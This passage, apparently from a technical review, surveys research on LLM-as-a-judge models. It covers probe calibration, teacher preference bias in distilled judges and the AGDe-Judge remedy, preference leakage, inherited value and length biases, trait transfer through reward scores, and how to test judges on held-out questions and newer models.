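Radharapu and colleagues split the roughly 23,000 pairs in PPE into training and test sets, and also tested the probes on two other benchmarks. They compared the probe with the confidence the judge stated in its text and with the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed. The table gives the expected calibration error for J1-Llama-8B, which groups verdicts by predicted confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a judge is right on 70% of the verdicts it gives 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 0.2.

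| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.213 | 0.260 | 0.069 |
| PPE Preference | 0.188 | 0.311 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| RewardBench | 0.007 | 0.078 | 0.190 |

The probe was the most accurate on three of the four benchmarks and needed about a tenth of the computation that ten samples require. On RewardBench, its confidence estimates were much too low because it was trained on PPE, where J1-Llama-8B is right on about 60% of pairs, compared with 86% on RewardBench. The judge's stated confidence is usually too high, so it is closer to the judge's actual accuracy on an easy benchmark.

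A probe can have a low calibration error and still fail to identify the judge's mistakes. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a probe that predicts 0.7 for every verdict has almost no calibration error but cannot show which verdicts to check. A developer who wants to send doubtful cases to a reviewer should also test whether accuracy rises with the probe's confidence. Radharapu and colleagues found that the probe marked fewer verdicts as highly confident than the judge did, and that a larger share of those verdicts were correct.

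### What a probe gives up

A probe that replaces the written verdict returns a number with no explanation. If a response gets a 0.4 for showing its working, a reviewer cannot tell whether a missing step or the style of the answer lowered the score. Narrow criteria make the score easier to interpret because they at least show which requirement failed.

In a single pass, the model also cannot work out an answer in writing. To judge the coat responses without a reference answer, it would have to compute the price of 36 euros in its hidden states. The results on JudgeBench are consistent with this limitation, since probes brought no improvement there, while judges trained to reason have scored 70% to 80%.

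Probes also require access to hidden states, which commercial APIs generally do not return. Developers must therefore run the judge model themselves, although the teacher can still be a commercial model, as GPT-4o was for the rubric probes. Each probe works only with the model and layer it was trained on. Developers who switch to a newer model can reuse the labels, but they must recompute the hidden states and refit the probe. If they change the prompt substantially, they need to test the probe again and probably train a new one.

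## Finding and reducing bias inherited from the labels

A judge that learns from a larger model's verdicts can pick up that model's tastes along with its skill. Language models tend to favour their own writing, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, showed that a small judge can learn to favour its teacher's writing too. They define teacher preference bias on pairs in which the teacher wrote one response and an unrelated model wrote the other. The judge has the bias if

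P(judge picks the teacher's response) ≫ P(reference labels pick the teacher's response)

Suppose GPT-4 wrote one response in each of 100 pairs, and people preferred it in 60 of them. A judge that picks GPT-4's response in 75 pairs picks it 15 percentage points more often than people did. Without the human labels, the judge's 75% rate wouldn't show bias, because GPT-4 often writes the better response.

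### Teacher preference bias in a 7-billion-parameter judge

Liu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on AutoJ-pairwise, about 3,400 response pairs, some of which include responses by GPT-4. They trained one version on GPT-4's critiques and verdicts, and others on judgments of the same pairs by GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B.

The main test was a filtered version of OffsetBias, a benchmark of misleading response pairs. In every pair, GPT-4 wrote the worse response and another model wrote the better one. GPT-4 had been instructed to go off topic, leave the answer incomplete or include factual errors. The reference labels always mark the other model's response as better, so every mistake a judge makes favours GPT-4. The last column averages accuracy over six standard benchmarks.

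| Source of Mistral-7B's training judgments | OffsetBias accuracy | Picks GPT-4's worse response | Standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.322 | 67.8% | 0.618 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.269 | 73.1% | 0.747 |
| GPT-4 | 0.182 | 81.8% | 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 64.0% | 0.750 |

The judge trained on GPT-4's judgments beat the one trained on GPT-3.5's on five of the six standard benchmarks but did much worse on OffsetBias. A developer who looked only at the standard results would probably have chosen the more biased judge.

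GPT-4's judgments caused only part of the error. A judge that guessed would pick GPT-4's response half the time, but the untrained model already picked it 67.8% of the time. Training on GPT-4's judgments raised that rate by 14.0 points, while training on GPT-3.5's judgments instead raised it by 5.3. The 8.7-point difference is specific to GPT-4 and makes up about a quarter of the GPT-4-trained judge's 31.8-point excess over guessing.

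The 8.7-point difference could be too low, because GPT-3.5 also comes from OpenAI and may share some of GPT-4's preferences. With Qwen2.5-7B as the comparison, the difference is 17.8 points, but that could be too high, because Qwen2.5-7B may be better at spotting off-topic answers. The paper does not report the teachers' own OffsetBias scores, which would help separate these explanations.

A student could acquire the bias even from a fair teacher. If GPT-4's responses really are better in 80% of the training pairs they appear in, a student can get 80% of those pairs right by recognising GPT-4's style. This may partly explain why training on GPT-3.5's judgments also lowered accuracy. It can't be the only reason, because a student trained on Qwen2.5-7B's judgments of the same pairs improved. A developer can weaken the shortcut by leaving the teacher's responses out of the training pairs, as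 JudgeLM's developers did when they used responses from eleven other models.

### Bias carried by critiques

A teacher supplies both a verdict and a critique, and either could pass the bias to the student. To isolate the effect of the critiques, Liu, Li and colleagues kept only the training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had given the same verdict, so the two students learned from identical verdicts but different critiques. They repeated the experiment with a second dataset, Preference Collection.

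| Training pairs | OffsetBias accuracy, GPT-3.5 as teacher | OffsetBias accuracy, GPT-4 as teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise, all | 0.269 | 0.182 | 8.7 points |
| AutoJ-pairwise, same verdict | 0.230 | 0.180 | 5.0 points |
| Preference Collection, all | 0.314 | 0.253 | 6.1 points |
| Preference Collection, same verdict | 0.320 | 0.247 | 7.3 points |

Different critiques were enough to produce a gap on both datasets. In one critique from the training data, GPT-4 gives credit for depth, citations and amount of information, which are typical of its own responses. A student trained on such critiques preferred a vivid, knowledgeable response that was off topic.

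The paper also concludes that biased verdicts contribute to the gap, because it shrank when both teachers' verdicts matched. But the gap shrank only with AutoJ-pairwise, and only because the GPT-3.5 student got worse. The GPT-4 student scored almost the same with and without the pairs the teachers disagreed on. The proposed remedy provides better evidence that the labels matter.

### Correcting the training data with a second model

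The remedy, AGDe-Judge, adds an assistant, a cheaper model that does not share the teacher's preference. It has three stages:

1. Filter the labels. The assistant judges every pair again. The researchers take 1,000 pairs on which it agrees with the teacher and train another model on them with DPO. That model then measures how clearly the labelled winner beats the loser, and pairs below a threshold drop out.
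2. Rewrite the critiques. The assistant lists severe flaws in both responses, then revises the teacher's critique to take them into account.
3. Fine-tune the small judge on the remaining pairs and the revised critiques.

The measure in the first stage is a margin:

t = log[p(w|q) / p₀(w|q)] − log[p(l|q) / p₀(l|q)]

Here q is the question, w is the response labelled better, l is the other response, p is the model after DPO and p₀ is the same model before it. If training made w three times as probable and l one-hundredth as probable, the margin is log 300 = 5.7, which is above the chosen threshold of 5, so the pair is kept. If l's probability had not changed, the margin would be log 3 = 1.1 and the pair would be removed.

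For the coat question, a GPT-4 critique might praise response A for explaining its steps. The assistant would list adding the two discounts together as a severe flaw, and the revised critique would begin with that error.

The table compares the method with simpler ways of using the same two models. The last column gives the average over the six standard benchmarks, first with GPT-3.5 as the assistant and then with Qwen2.5-7B.

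| Training data or method | OffsetBias, GPT-3.5 as assistant | OffsetBias, Qwen2.5-7B as assistant | Standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's judgments | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.744 |
| The assistant's judgments | 0.269 | 0.360 | 0.747 / 0.750 |
| Both sets mixed | 0.194 | 0.335 | 0.737 / 0.747 |
| GPT-4's judgments, filtered by margin | 0.207 | 0.204 | 0.770 / 0.762 |
| Two judges with averaged weights | 0.293 | 0.340 | 0.761 / 0.768 |
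| AGDe-Judge | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.771 / 0.771 |

AGDe-Judge had the best OffsetBias score with either assistant and did not lose accuracy elsewhere, but its lead over some alternatives was small. With Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant, it scored 1.3 points higher than a judge trained on the assistant's judgments alone, and 3.3 points higher than a merge of the judges trained on each model's judgments. Merging also doesn't require rewriting critiques. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the merged judge scored 0.293, higher than either judge it came from.

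Both corrections helped. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, filtering the labels alone gave 0.274 and revising the critiques alone gave 0.335. Listing the flaws first also mattered. When the assistant only rephrased GPT-4's critiques, the score was 0.320.

The top figure of 0.391 is probably somewhat inflated, because the paper compares thresholds on the same benchmarks it uses for its main results. The figure fell to 0.277 with a threshold of 0 and to 0.239 with a threshold of 10. Even at 0.391, the judge picked GPT-4's deliberately flawed response 61% of the time. All the experiments used GPT-4 as the teacher and Mistral-7B as the student.

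### Preference leakage

Bias towards a teacher can also arise when the judge has had no special training. If a developer trains a model on text from GPT-4o and then has GPT-4o judge it, the model's style will be much like the judge's own, which can inflate its scores. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this effect preference leakage. It can occur if the judge and the model that generated the training text are the same, if one descends from the other, or if they belong to the same family.

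The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the fine-tuned models two at a time on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0.

Let WR(i,j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student trained on model i's text. The preference leakage score for two models is

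PLS(i,j) = ½ [ (WR(i,i) − A(i,j)) / A(i,j) + (WR(j,j) − A(j,i)) / A(j,i) ]

A(i,j) = [WR(i,i) + WR(i,j)] / 2

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

| Two models serving as generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
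| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score does not identify which judge is biased. Ignoring ties, one student's win is the other's loss, so both halves of the formula measure the same disagreement between the judges. Suppose GPT-4o splits its verdicts evenly between the two students and Gemini picks its own student 70% of the time. The score is 21%, although only Gemini departs from an even split. Every large score in the table involves Gemini, so the results are as consistent with a difference in preferences between Gemini and the other two models as with a bias common to all three.

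The evidence for an effect of relatedness is more convincing because the score falls as the connection weakens. These figures come from the Mistral-7B students linked to GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself trained on the judge's text, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The source had itself trained on the judge's text, new prompts | 22.3% |
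| Same family, same series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

Nearly all of the leakage therefore remained after an extra generation of training. As other data was mixed in, leakage fell roughly in proportion to the share of related text, with no threshold below which it disappeared. The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 5.2% when a generator supplied only preferences between responses, for DPO.

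The bias seems to come mainly from style. The judges could not reliably tell which responses came from their own students, but a small BERT classifier identified the source 82.4% of the time. In a later run with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, a rewriting model removed stylistic habits from the responses while keeping their meaning, and the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting habits instead lowered it to 9.8%.

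For a developer who has human labels, the paper offers a measure that does show the direction of the bias:

error bias = (share of the other model's deserved wins that the judge gives to the related student) − (share of the related student's deserved wins that the judge gives to the other model)

GPT-4's error bias towards its students was 17.8 points. Instructing GPT-4 to be fair did not reduce the bias (18.3 points), but having it reason before giving a verdict reduced it to 15.6. Adjusting its scores using a held-out set reduced the bias to 7.3.

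These judges were large models working from prompts. A small judge distilled from GPT-4 may also favour models trained on GPT-4's text, because it learned from GPT-4 too, but the experiments did not include such a judge. Until someone tests one, the safest course is to use judges unrelated to the models they evaluate. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) evaluates a distilled model with three judges from families other than the teacher's and the student's.

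If a judge has to evaluate a related model, comparing it with a control judge helps to show how much of its preference for that model is unusual. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, counts a judge as biased towards a related model only if its preference exceeds that of a control judge from neither family and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

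### Bias from the base model and from general training

Some biases are present before anyone collects a label. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models by having them score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

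Across ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, a medium-sized difference (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). The same pattern appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models, and it persisted when the researchers trained new reward models with identical data and settings. Better labels would therefore not necessarily remove this kind of bias.

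General training can add other biases. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. This training turns a raw model into an assistant, and it included no examples meant to teach the judging task. At every stage, the models judged 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family.

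Models trained to write more predictably showed no clear sign of coming to prefer predictable stories, which the researchers had expected might happen. Their preference for longer stories did grow. The researchers measured this preference as the effect of a one-unit difference in log length on the probability of choosing a story, with predictability held fixed.

| Judge and question | Length effect, base model | Length effect, final model |
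|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, "more creative" | +0.005 | +0.108 |
| Zephyr, "more creative" | +0.121 | +0.202 |
| OLMo-2, "better" | −0.069 | −0.158 |
| Zephyr, "better" | +0.071 | +0.175 |

With a coefficient of +0.108, a story twice as long gains about 7 percentage points (0.108 × log 2). But changing a single word in the prompt, so that it asked which story was better, reversed the bias and moved OLMo-2 towards shorter stories.

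The judges also relied more on position after training. When they were asked which story was more creative, the average difference between a judge's probabilities in the two orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr. On the same question, Zephyr's base model preferred a story to a copy with its words scrambled 88% of the time, but after supervised fine-tuning it did so only 13% of the time. The fine-tuned model still preferred the original story when asked which text was better. All these results come from ten writing prompts, and some of the stories stopped mid-sentence at a length limit.

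In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models fine-tuned as judges by adding misleading cues to response pairs with human preference labels and counting how many correct verdicts became wrong. For the coat question, a cue might be an invented reference: "According to the Handbook of Retail Pricing, the coat costs 35 euros." The 12 types of cue also included length, attractive formatting, a confident tone and a claim that most people prefer the worse response.

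Counting only newly wrong verdicts makes an erratic judge look biased, because some of its verdicts change at random. The table therefore also gives the net loss of accuracy, which subtracts the newly correct verdicts from the newly wrong ones.

| Judge | Accuracy before the cues | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Net loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 75.8% | 22.2% | 10.3 points |
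| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 71.8% | 26.9% | 10.4 points |
| JudgeLM-7B | 53.4% | 31.6% | 10.7 points |
| Selene Mini (8B) | 75.2% | 23.9% | 14.4 points |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 66.1% | 42.4% | 20.0 points |
| Auto-J (13B) | 65.6% | 38.5% | 21.0 points |

JudgeLM, Prometheus 2 and Auto-J were trained on GPT-4's judgments. Prometheus 2 and Auto-J were especially vulnerable to irrelevant detail, which reversed 68.6% and 75.1% of their correct verdicts, respectively, compared with 15.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. This is consistent with Liu, Li and colleagues' observation that GPT-4's critiques favored depth and information. Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning encourages judges to rely on such cues. The comparison cannot confirm this because the fine-tuned judges started from older models, which the researchers did not test before fine-tuning.

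### When a student filters out its teacher's errors

Distillation can average out a teacher's random errors, but teacher preference is much harder to filter out because even a small model can recognise where a response came from, as the BERT result shows.

Training may strengthen a mild preference. Suppose a teacher compares its own responses with equally good alternatives and picks its own 70% of the time. A student that recognises the teacher's style will learn to give the teacher's response a 0.7 probability of being better. If the student then always picks the more probable verdict, which also removes random errors, it will choose the teacher's response every time. This calculation assumes an idealised student, and no experiment has compared a teacher's self-preference with its student's on the same pairs.

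The same reasoning applies to length. *PRIMEAPE* compares how often judges and people choose the longer response. GPT-4o-mini chose it 11.3 points more often than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B chose it 1.9 points less often. Distilling GPT-4o-mini into Qwen2.5-7B could therefore give the smaller model a bias toward longer responses that it did not have.

*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a student model that did much better than its sources at ranking children's stories by how well they fitted a given culture. Llama-3.1-8B graded the training stories, and a cross-encoder, a ranking model that reads the request and the story together, learned from those grades. The cross-encoder then taught an embedding model, which turns the request and the story into separate lists of numbers and compares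 them. Yi-1.5-9B, a judge from another model family, supplied the test grades.

The main measure, nDCG@5, compares the top five stories with the best possible five. ERR@5 estimates how soon a reader going down the list would find a satisfying story. Higher scores are better on both.

| Ranking method | nDCG@5 | ERR@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.571 | 0.817 |
| Cross-encoder (the teacher) | 0.577 | 0.479 |
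| Llama-3.1-8B's own grades | 0.689 | 0.837 |
| Embedding model (the student) | 0.771 | 0.614 |

On the first measure, the student beat both the cross-encoder and the judge behind it, and Nahhas and colleagues suggest that the student's simpler design filtered out judge-specific noise. That explanation is doubtful because the cross-encoder was barely better than random order, so the student could have learned little from it, and on ERR@5 the student did worse than random order. The paper also describes the student in one place as trained by distillation and in another as an unmodified model. If it was unmodified, its score shows only that the original embedding model was good at the task.

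Using one model family for training labels and another for test grades is still sound. If Llama supplied both, a student that copied its quirks would get credit for them.

### Traits passed on through a judge's scores

When a biased judge's scores serve as rewards, the policy trained on them may also learn the judge's preferences, even if the text it writes has nothing to do with them. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this with policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters that wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, prompted or fine-tuned to like one animal. The reward for each list was the log probability the judge assigned to it.

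Each policy trained with GRPO for 80 steps. To separate the animal preference from the other effects of training, Kim and Choi paired every run with one whose judge preferred a different animal. They measured

S = ½ [ΔB(first judge) − ΔB(second judge)]

where B is the policy's average log probability for the first animal's name minus that for the second, over 40 questions about preferences. ΔB is the change in B during training. A positive S means that each policy moved towards its own judge's animal relative to the other policy.

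After a correction for the number of tests, the judge's preference passed to the policy in 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and animals. Six of these used lists of only numbers. A judge that scored a certain animal higher also gave slightly higher scores to larger or smaller numbers, and GRPO turned these small differences in score between lists into policy updates. The transfer disappeared when both policies received the average of the two judges' scores.

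The effects were small. A typical S of 0.035 changes the relative odds of the two names by about 7% between the paired runs. The animals named in the policies' answers rarely changed. Kim and Choi found similar effects with judges that favored rude or harsh answers, but those judges shifted the policy's implied choices by at most one percentage point, and some policies moved away from the judge's preference.

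No transfer was detected when the judge came from another model family or had 8 billion parameters. A developer can therefore lower the risk by building the judge and the policy on different base models. The reward was also unusual because it was based on the probability the judge assigned to the response's text, while most judges grade a response against instructions. It is unknown whether ordinary grades carry hidden traits in the same way.

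### Judges trained by reinforcement learning, and probes

No published experiment appears to have measured teacher preference bias in a judge trained by reinforcement learning, or in a probe. The training mechanism suggests that RLVR can pass on this bias, because the judge earns a reward for matching verdicts in which the teacher favoured itself, even though it does not imitate the teacher's critiques. If training starts with the teacher's reasoning traces, the critiques can carry bias as well.

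The closest evidence on reducing inherited bias comes from JudgeLRM, where GRPO raised the judge's agreement with people more than its agreement with GPT-4, which supplied the labels. But the researchers did not test the judge separately on GPT-4's own responses. J1 uses constructed pairs instead of a teacher's verdicts, and its consistency reward addresses only position bias.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce bias if the training pairs target it. Zhou and colleagues added misleading cues to the worse response in each training pair, so a judge that followed the cue lost its reward. They report that bias fell across their 12 types, which did not include teacher preference, and that general accuracy stayed largely intact.

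A probe can avoid some of the biases in a judge's verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram located the parts of the network that carry position and length bias. Switching those parts off changed the verdicts, which suggests that these biases are partly separate from the information about quality. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used probes on four judges to predict, before each verdict, whether reordering the responses would change it. The probes also worked on a second benchmark without further training.

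However, a probe learns whatever separates its labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained their probes on human labels, and the probes still lost much of their accuracy without length and other surface cues. The INSPECTOR probes of Li, Zhang and colleagues learned from DeepSeek-V3's ratings, so any preference in those ratings that shows up in the hidden states could pass to the probes. A direct test would take little compute. It would fit one probe to a teacher's labels and another to human labels for the same pairs, then compare how often each picks the teacher's responses.

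| Where the bias enters | Bias | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's verdicts, used in fine-tuning | Teacher preference | Filtering labels as well as revising critiques raised accuracy from 0.335 to 0.391 | Measured with one teacher and one student |
| Teacher's critiques, used in fine-tuning | Teacher preference | Gaps of 5.0 and 7.3 points between students with identical labels | Measured with the same student |
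| Teacher's verdicts, used as the check in RLVR | Teacher preference | The reward pays for matching the teacher | Inferred |
| Teacher's ratings, used to fit a probe | Teacher preference | The probe learns to predict the ratings | Inferred |
| Human labels, used to fit a probe | Length and other surface cues | Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6% without them | Measured |
| Related text in the evaluated model's training data | Preference leakage | Scores of up to 27.9% | Measured for large prompted judges, inferred for small distilled ones |
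| Judge's scores, used to reward a policy | The judge's unrelated preferences | Transfer in 17 of 48 combinations | Measured, but small and only with a shared base model |
| Base model | Values such as freedom or love | Differences between reward models trained on identical data | Measured |
| General assistant training | Length and position | Stronger effects after training, depending on the question | Measured in two model families |

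## Testing the judge on new questions, new models and independent labels

A judge's test score is too high if the test material is too similar to the training material. Developers can avoid this with four precautions, in this order:

1. Hold out whole questions. If any response to the coat question is in the training set, no response to it belongs in the test set. Otherwise the judge may remember that the answer is 36 euros and spot it in a response it has never seen.
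2. Score the judge against labels that its teacher did not write, such as an answer key or human verdicts.
3. Show every pair in both orders. Besides position-consistent accuracy, report how often the verdict changes, because an average can hide this. In *PRIMEAPE*, Qwen3-32B favoured neither position overall but kept its verdict in only 68% of comparisons.
4. Include responses from models that contributed nothing to the training data, preferably newer ones.

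Questions have to be held out first, before anyone collects responses or labels. A judge that passes all four tests may still be a poor reward for training another model, because in earlier experiments agreement on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of how well a judge worked as a reward.

### Labels that the teacher did not write

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, August 2026) describes training small models to sort users' prompts into seven categories of harm. This task is narrower than judging responses but has the same labelling problem. The teacher, Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, labelled about 97,000 training prompts and none of the 6,361 test prompts. The labels for the 5,761 harmful test prompts came from public benchmarks. The researchers took the other 600 test prompts, all harmless, from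 the training sources before the teacher labelled the training data.

| Model | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, the teacher | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, a student | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter student | 77.1% | 10.3% |

If the teacher had labelled the test prompts, it would by definition have blocked every "harmful" one and no "harmless" ones. DistilBERT would have been marked wrong whenever it caught a harmful prompt that the teacher missed. The students would also have been marked correct for missing the same harmful prompts as the teacher. For example, the teacher's labels would have hidden that the teacher and its students all caught only about 14% of the prompts in the "harmful advice" category.

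The test has two weaknesses. The researchers converted each benchmark's labels into their own seven categories without checking the converted labels against human judgment. They also chose the teacher partly because it scored best on these same test prompts, which gives it a slight advantage over its students.

Labels from a second large model are only partly independent. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges had an average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.46 with one another and 0.28 with the human annotators. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and it differed from the human label.

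Reading the judge's explanations does not replace independent labels. When annotators read only the explanation for a wrong verdict, 87% of the time they could tell which verdict the judge had given, so wrong verdicts usually came with explanations that supported them.

### How precise a test is

Small test sets give imprecise results. The 95% interval for an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is approximately

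p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

A judge that is right on 85% of 500 pairs has a standard error of 0.016, so its 95% interval is 3.1 points either way, from 81.9% to 88.1%. If a second judge scores 87% on another 500 pairs, the difference is 2 points, but the combined uncertainty of the two scores is 4.3 points either way, so the second judge could easily be the worse one. Narrowing that interval to 2 points either way would take about 2,300 pairs for each judge.

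Testing both judges on the same pairs is more precise, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. If only the first judge is right on b pairs and only the second on c pairs, then

difference = (c − b)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

Suppose b is 10 and c is 20. The second judge still leads by 2 points on the 500 pairs, and the interval is 2.1 points either way, which is half as wide as before but just includes zero. The advantage of pairing shrinks when the judges disagree more often. If b were 30 and c were 40, the interval would be 3.3 points either way.

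These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, which is not true when several pairs share a question. *PRIMEAPE* has 200 Hindi comparisons from only 20 instructions. If a judge misunderstands one instruction, it may get all ten pairs for that instruction wrong. The benchmark therefore bases its intervals for position bias on instructions instead of pairs. A common way to do this is the bootstrap, in which a program draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs for each question it draws, and recalculates the accuracy. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

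### How long a fine-tuned judge stays accurate

*On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests fine-tuned judges on new questions and on responses written by newer models. The first version, from September 2025, covered only mathematics. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 added multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, such as law and psychology.

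The mathematics problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems with known answers. The researchers divided nine models into two groups by how often they solved these problems. The four weaker models, which were mostly older, were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the five stronger ones 42% to 50%. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect response from the same model, so a judge could not do well by recognising which model wrote a response. No judge trained on responses from its own base model.

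The answer key determined which response was better, and GPT-4o wrote several critiques of each pair. The researchers trained judges in three ways: SFT on critiques that reached the right verdict, DPO with those critiques as chosen and ones that reached the wrong verdict as rejected, and both losses combined. They trained each judge on about 70,000 examples from either the weaker or the stronger models.

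The table gives position-consistent accuracy on 2,500 pairs per test set, all from questions that were not in the training data. Guessing would score 25%. The weaker and stronger test sets use the same questions.

| Judge and recipe | Trained on weaker, tested on weaker | Trained on weaker, tested on stronger | Trained on stronger, tested on stronger | Trained on stronger, tested on weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
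| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% | 42.6% |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Ministral-8B, both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 45.9% |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
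| Mistral-24B, both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

Every judge trained on weaker models' responses did worse on stronger models' responses, by 3.6 points on average. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalise, but the three models scored 3.5 points lower on the stronger responses even before training. Most of the drop may be because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot.

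The effect of changing the training data is better evidence that judges go out of date. Judges trained on stronger models' responses scored 4.1 points higher on average than judges trained on weaker models' responses when judging stronger models, and only 1.1 points lower when judging weaker models. A developer who can train only one judge would therefore do better to use responses from the newest models available.

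Newer training data improved results by 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT, and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with DPO and the combined recipe. The paper also reports that larger judges benefit more, citing a 7.6-point gain for Mistral-24B with DPO as an example. But its results table shows a gain of 4.4 points for that judge, almost the same as the 4.3 points for Ministral-8B with DPO. The 7.6-point gain is for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe.

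Updating a judge by continual training takes less compute. Singh and colleagues trained the DPO judges, which had learned from weaker models' responses, for one more epoch on stronger models' responses. The table shows the judges' accuracy on the stronger models' responses.

| Judge, trained with DPO | Weaker only | Weaker, then stronger | Stronger only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
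| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Only the Llama judge improved noticeably. Judges retrained from scratch still scored 3.7 to 4.3 points higher than continually trained ones, although the researchers write that the benefit of retraining "largely disappears" after continual training. The retrained judges may have scored higher because they had three epochs on the stronger responses instead of one. A setting that let the judges move further from their starting point raised the Llama judge to 38.4% but left the other two worse than before the update. On weaker models' responses, the continually trained judges in the table stayed within 2 points of their original accuracy.

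### The loss on unseen questions

Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on new responses to questions from the training set, to measure how much the judges depend on familiar questions. Accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 4.9 points on average. For example, Ministral-8B with the combined recipe scored 67.3% on familiar questions and 60.9% on unseen ones when trained and tested on stronger models' responses. For Mistral-24B, the figures were 81.3% and 71.1%.

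The untrained models scored about the same on both sets, so the familiar questions were not much easier. The trained judges had probably memorised some of the answers. Their accuracy was lower on new questions than on familiar ones, by an average of 2.5 points with SFT and 6.0 points with the other recipes, which also improved most of the judges more. Testing a judge on new responses to its training questions would overestimate its accuracy on new questions by about these amounts.

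All of these losses were smaller on the multiple-choice questions, which depend more on knowledge than on long calculations. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, judges trained on weaker models' responses lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on stronger models' responses, and judges lost 1.2 to 4.5 points on unseen questions. The loss in one subject therefore does not reliably predict the loss in another. The newest model in the study is from March 2025, so the results do not show how much a judge loses on responses from the much stronger models of late 2026.

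### Did fine-tuning turn judges into narrow classifiers?

Concern about how well fine-tuned judges generalise goes back to *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), which tested four judges with 7 or 13 billion parameters: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. Each did well on the test set published with it, but most did much worse on other test sets.

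The clearest failures came from changing the judging format. Prometheus was trained to score one response at a time, and on its own test set its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When it chose between two responses from JudgeLM's test set, it was right 24.6% of the time. Scoring the two responses separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54.2%, still far below JudgeLM's 82.4%. JudgeLM, which was trained to compare pairs, had a correlation of only 0.40 on Prometheus's test set.

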